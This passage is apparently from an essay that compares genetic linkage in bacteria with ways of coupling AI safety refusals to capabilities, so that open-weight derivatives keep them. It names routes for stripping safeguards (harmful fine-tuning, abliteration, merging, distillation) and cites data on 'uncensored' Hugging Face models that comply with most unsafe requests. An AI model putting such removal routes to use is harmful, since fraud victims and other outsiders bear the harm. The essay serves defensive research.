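Queller (2019), in *Pleiotropy and synergistic cooperation*, agrees that evolution can eventually break such links, but argues that a temporary link may be enough. Some kinds of cooperation become more beneficial as they become more common. A link could make cooperators common enough for cooperation to sustain itself, even if the link later broke.

Safeguards might become more valuable as they become more common, for instance if insurers or app stores came to expect them. A coupling that lasted a few years could then have a permanent effect on which derivatives spread. This is speculation, since nobody has shown that demand for guarded derivatives rises as they become more common.

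*Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups* also defends the idea, with an argument about competition between groups. Cheats ruin the group they arise in, so groups with linked traits, which produce fewer cheats, outlast the others. This argument applies poorly to AI models because an unguarded derivative doesn't harm the guarded derivatives of the same original. Most of the harm falls on people outside the family of models, such as fraud victims, so having many unguarded members doesn't cause the family to die out.

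Mitri and Foster, in *Pleiotropy and the low cost of individual traits promote cooperation*, studied mutations that remove one cooperative trait but leave the shared control gene intact. They compared two mutants of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, one missing the whole control circuit for a digestive enzyme and the other missing only the enzyme. They argue that a single cooperative trait places little burden on the cell, so a mutant that loses only that trait gains little and need not undermine the protection.

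In the calculation, this means a smaller gain for the escaped variant. With a gain of 0.01 instead of 0.05, the variant would need about 305 rounds, rather than 134, to become as common as the guarded derivatives. Developers can reduce the gain without any coupling by making models that refuse fewer harmless requests, which gives ordinary users less reason to look for an unguarded version.

### Genes written on top of each other

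Genetic engineers have built a much tighter link than pleiotropy usually provides. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, so the same stretch can code for two different proteins if reading starts one letter later. A mutation that damages one protein will often damage the other. In 2019, Tomasz Blazejewski, Hsing-I Ho and Harris Wang of Columbia University published a method for designing such overlaps. *New Designer Proteins Come with Built-In Safeguards*, an article from Columbia's medical centre, describes how their program searches hundreds of thousands of known gene sequences for changes that both proteins are likely to tolerate.

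The Columbia group used the method to stop engineered genes from spreading, by writing such a gene and a gene for a poison into the same stretch of DNA. The engineered bacteria carry an antidote, but any other bacterium that picks up the DNA dies. In another design, overlapping part of a gene with an essential gene severely limited which mutations that part could tolerate. These experiments didn't test how many generations an overlap can keep a gene working if the gene burdens its host.

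In *Prolonging genetic circuit stability through adaptive evolution of overlapping genes*, Chlebek, Leonard and colleagues (2023) placed a poison gene, which cells benefit from losing, inside a gene for making isoleucine, a nutrient the cells can't live without. They grew ten separate populations for about 130 generations without isoleucine in their food, so the cells had to keep the outer gene working. They tracked the escape ratio, the share of cells in which the poison no longer worked.

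In three of the ten populations, about one cell in 100,000 had escaped by the end of the experiment. In the other seven, the share of escaped cells had passed 10% by about generation 113. Populations without the overlap reached that level in 20 to 40 generations, so the overlap delayed escape in every population and protected some for the whole experiment.

Chlebek and colleagues sequenced one cell from each population. In the three populations with the most escapes, the cell had deleted the whole poison gene and could still make isoleucine. The link was incomplete because the poison gene sat in a part of the outer gene that the cells could do without. The cells from the other seven populations had kept the poison gene but carried mutations that reduced how much poison they made, so the linked trait burdened them less.

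When the researchers added isoleucine to the food, the cells no longer needed the outer gene, so it stopped protecting the poison gene. The poison gene soon stopped working in all ten populations. An unprotected rival model has the same effect because it offers another source of the capability that was supposed to make the safeguard worth keeping.

An overlap can help preserve a gene even when it doesn't strongly penalize most mutations. *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications* describes a system in which only 13% of mutations in the protected gene slowed growth more than tenfold. The gene still lasted more than 150 generations, compared with 50 without the overlap.

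Foo, Uruthirapathy and colleagues (2025) report the strongest published result in *Genetic Entanglement Enables Ultrastable Biocontainment in the Mammalian Gut*. To destroy engineered DNA once it left a warm body, they used an enzyme that cuts it up below 18 °C. They overlapped the gene for this enzyme with a gene that protects the cell from its own toxin, so a mutation that ruined the enzyme would usually kill the cell. The final version let fewer than one cell in ten billion escape, compared with about one in 100,000 without the overlap.

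Reaching that result took several attempts, and the first version reduced escapes only about tenfold. In one design, 59 of the 75 escapes caused by a piece of mobile DNA occurred in the part of the enzyme gene that the overlap didn't cover. After the researchers rewrote a vulnerable sequence there, 28 of 30 such escapes occurred in a different piece of DNA, at the spot the enzyme was supposed to cut. Each time they closed one route, most of the remaining escapes came through another. A defence against harmful fine-tuning would face the same problem, because people could switch to abliteration, merging or distillation.

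### Where the comparison fails

A link that only one mutation in ten billion can break is very strong against random mutation, but attackers choose changes they expect to break the defence. A skilled genetic engineer could also get around overlapping genes by writing out the essential gene separately and putting it back. The biological results are so a better guide to accidental loss of safeguards than to deliberate removal.

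A cell that loses an essential gene dies and can't pass on the mutation, but a damaged AI model is still a file that someone can store, repair or combine with another model.

Bacteria mostly inherit their genes from a single parent cell, so a working link between genes passes down to later generations. AI models can also be derived through merging and distillation, which can fail to pass on the link between a safeguard and a capability.

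### What is known about real derivatives

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, the largest study of inheritance among derivatives, mapped the family trees of models on Hugging Face. The researchers compared the descriptions that uploaders attach to their models, which list details such as licence, languages and type of task. They didn't test how the models behave, so the study offers no direct evidence about safeguards.

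Licences are the nearest thing to a safeguard in the data, because some forbid harmful uses. A derivative's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of 320,065 cases, and the changes were mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include its terms, but the two most common replacements are standard licences with no such conditions. The researchers infer that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. The 15% figure is weak evidence of how often derivatives lose refusal, because changing a licence label takes a few seconds and has no effect on the model.

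Two derivatives of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which suggests that people adapt models in similar ways for similar reasons. Assuming a constant loss rate of 2% is therefore too simple, because people would probably remove safeguards in bursts, soon after the release of a model that many of them want without its refusals.

The ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. Constant fitness can't describe this growth, and it leaves open how long a round lasts. If a round is a week, the escaped variant needs more than two and a half years to catch up with the guarded derivatives, and by then people may have moved on to a newer model. If a round is one generation of derivatives, the variant may never catch up. When the researchers recorded the family of IBM's Granite 3.1, it had 147 members but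 only five generations. Only two of the original model's 18 direct derivatives had derivatives of their own.

Families like this also keep gaining guarded copies because people return to the developer's original. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tenth of all copies in each round come straight from the original and the rest from existing derivatives. Without coupling, and with unguarded derivatives still holding their 0.05 advantage, the guarded share settles at about 79% instead of falling to zero. Much of what a coupling is meant to achieve for ordinary users may therefore happen anyway, as long as the original remains easy to find and most people start from it.

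In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for derivatives without safeguards, using words such as "uncensored" and "abliterated" that appear in the names, tags and descriptions of language models. He found 8,608 repositories, which are pages that usually hold one model each. He gave unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models, which complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Some modified models with 14 billion weights complied as often as versions with 70 billion.

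The number of repositories is a poor measure of how many derivatives lack safeguards. The search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which also pick up models whose makers never tried to remove refusal. The search misses models that lost refusal by accident, because their makers may not know to mention it. Descriptions are also getting less informative. In the family-tree study, the average derivative's description was about half as long as its parent's.

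The top 5% of uploaders accounted for more than 60% of the downloads of these models. This fits the idea that a few skilled people remove the safeguards and everyone else uses the results. It also means that an average fitness for unguarded derivatives hides the few popular uploads that account for most of the spread.

Download counts don't measure users, as Sokhansanj points out. Hugging Face counts downloads per repository and doesn't publish how many different people made them. Someone who runs a model on a new rented computer each day may download it every time. The public figures cover only the past month or all time, and they aren't available for some repositories. The counts also leave out use through hosting companies, although this probably matters little for unguarded models, since Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 available through OpenRouter, a service that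 connects users to many hosted models.

### What the data can fix

The existing data pin down none of the numbers in the calculation, but researchers could measure some of them.

| Quantity | Invented value | What the data offer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of copies that lose the safeguard each round | 2% | Family trees to sample from, but no tests of whether each derivative still refuses |
| Extra demand for unguarded derivatives | 0.05 | Download counts, which don't measure users |
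| Cost of losing a coupled safeguard | 0.25 | Capability scores from experiments, with no data on how users respond |
| Escaped variants at the start | 1 per 10,000 | Tests showing that people can make them, but not how many are in circulation |
| Length of a round | Not set | Upload dates, and the growth curves of large families |

The loss rate is the easiest to measure. Researchers could sample parent models that refuse harmful requests, test one derivative of each and count how many derivatives no longer refuse. If the true rate is 2%, they would find about 20 losses in a sample of 1,000 pairs, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. They would need to separate fine-tuned derivatives from quantized ones, because quantization involves no training that could weaken refusal. Quantized models made up 13 of the 18 direct derivatives of Granite 3.1.

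With the loss rate known, repeated counts could give the extra demand. In the calculation without coupling, the ratio of unguarded to guarded derivatives, x, changes in each round to

x(next) = (w · x + u) / (1 − u),

where w is the fitness of unguarded derivatives and u is the loss rate. A rise in x could come from either, so counts over time can't separate demand from loss unless researchers measure one of them independently. They would also have to weight each derivative by how much people use it. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) suggests one way to do this. It surveyed 320,102 language-model services that people run on their own machines and leave reachable from the internet, and found that such services often reveal which model they use. This would still miss everyone who runs a model privately, and people who want one without safeguards may be especially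 likely to do so.

Measuring how coupling affects which derivatives spread would require a coupled model that many people adapt. A developer could release coupled and uncoupled versions of a model and compare how often unguarded derivatives of each appear and how many people download them. But people who wanted an unguarded model would start from the uncoupled version. A cleaner comparison would use a coupled and an uncoupled model family of similar quality from different developers, though other open-weight models would still influence what people chose.
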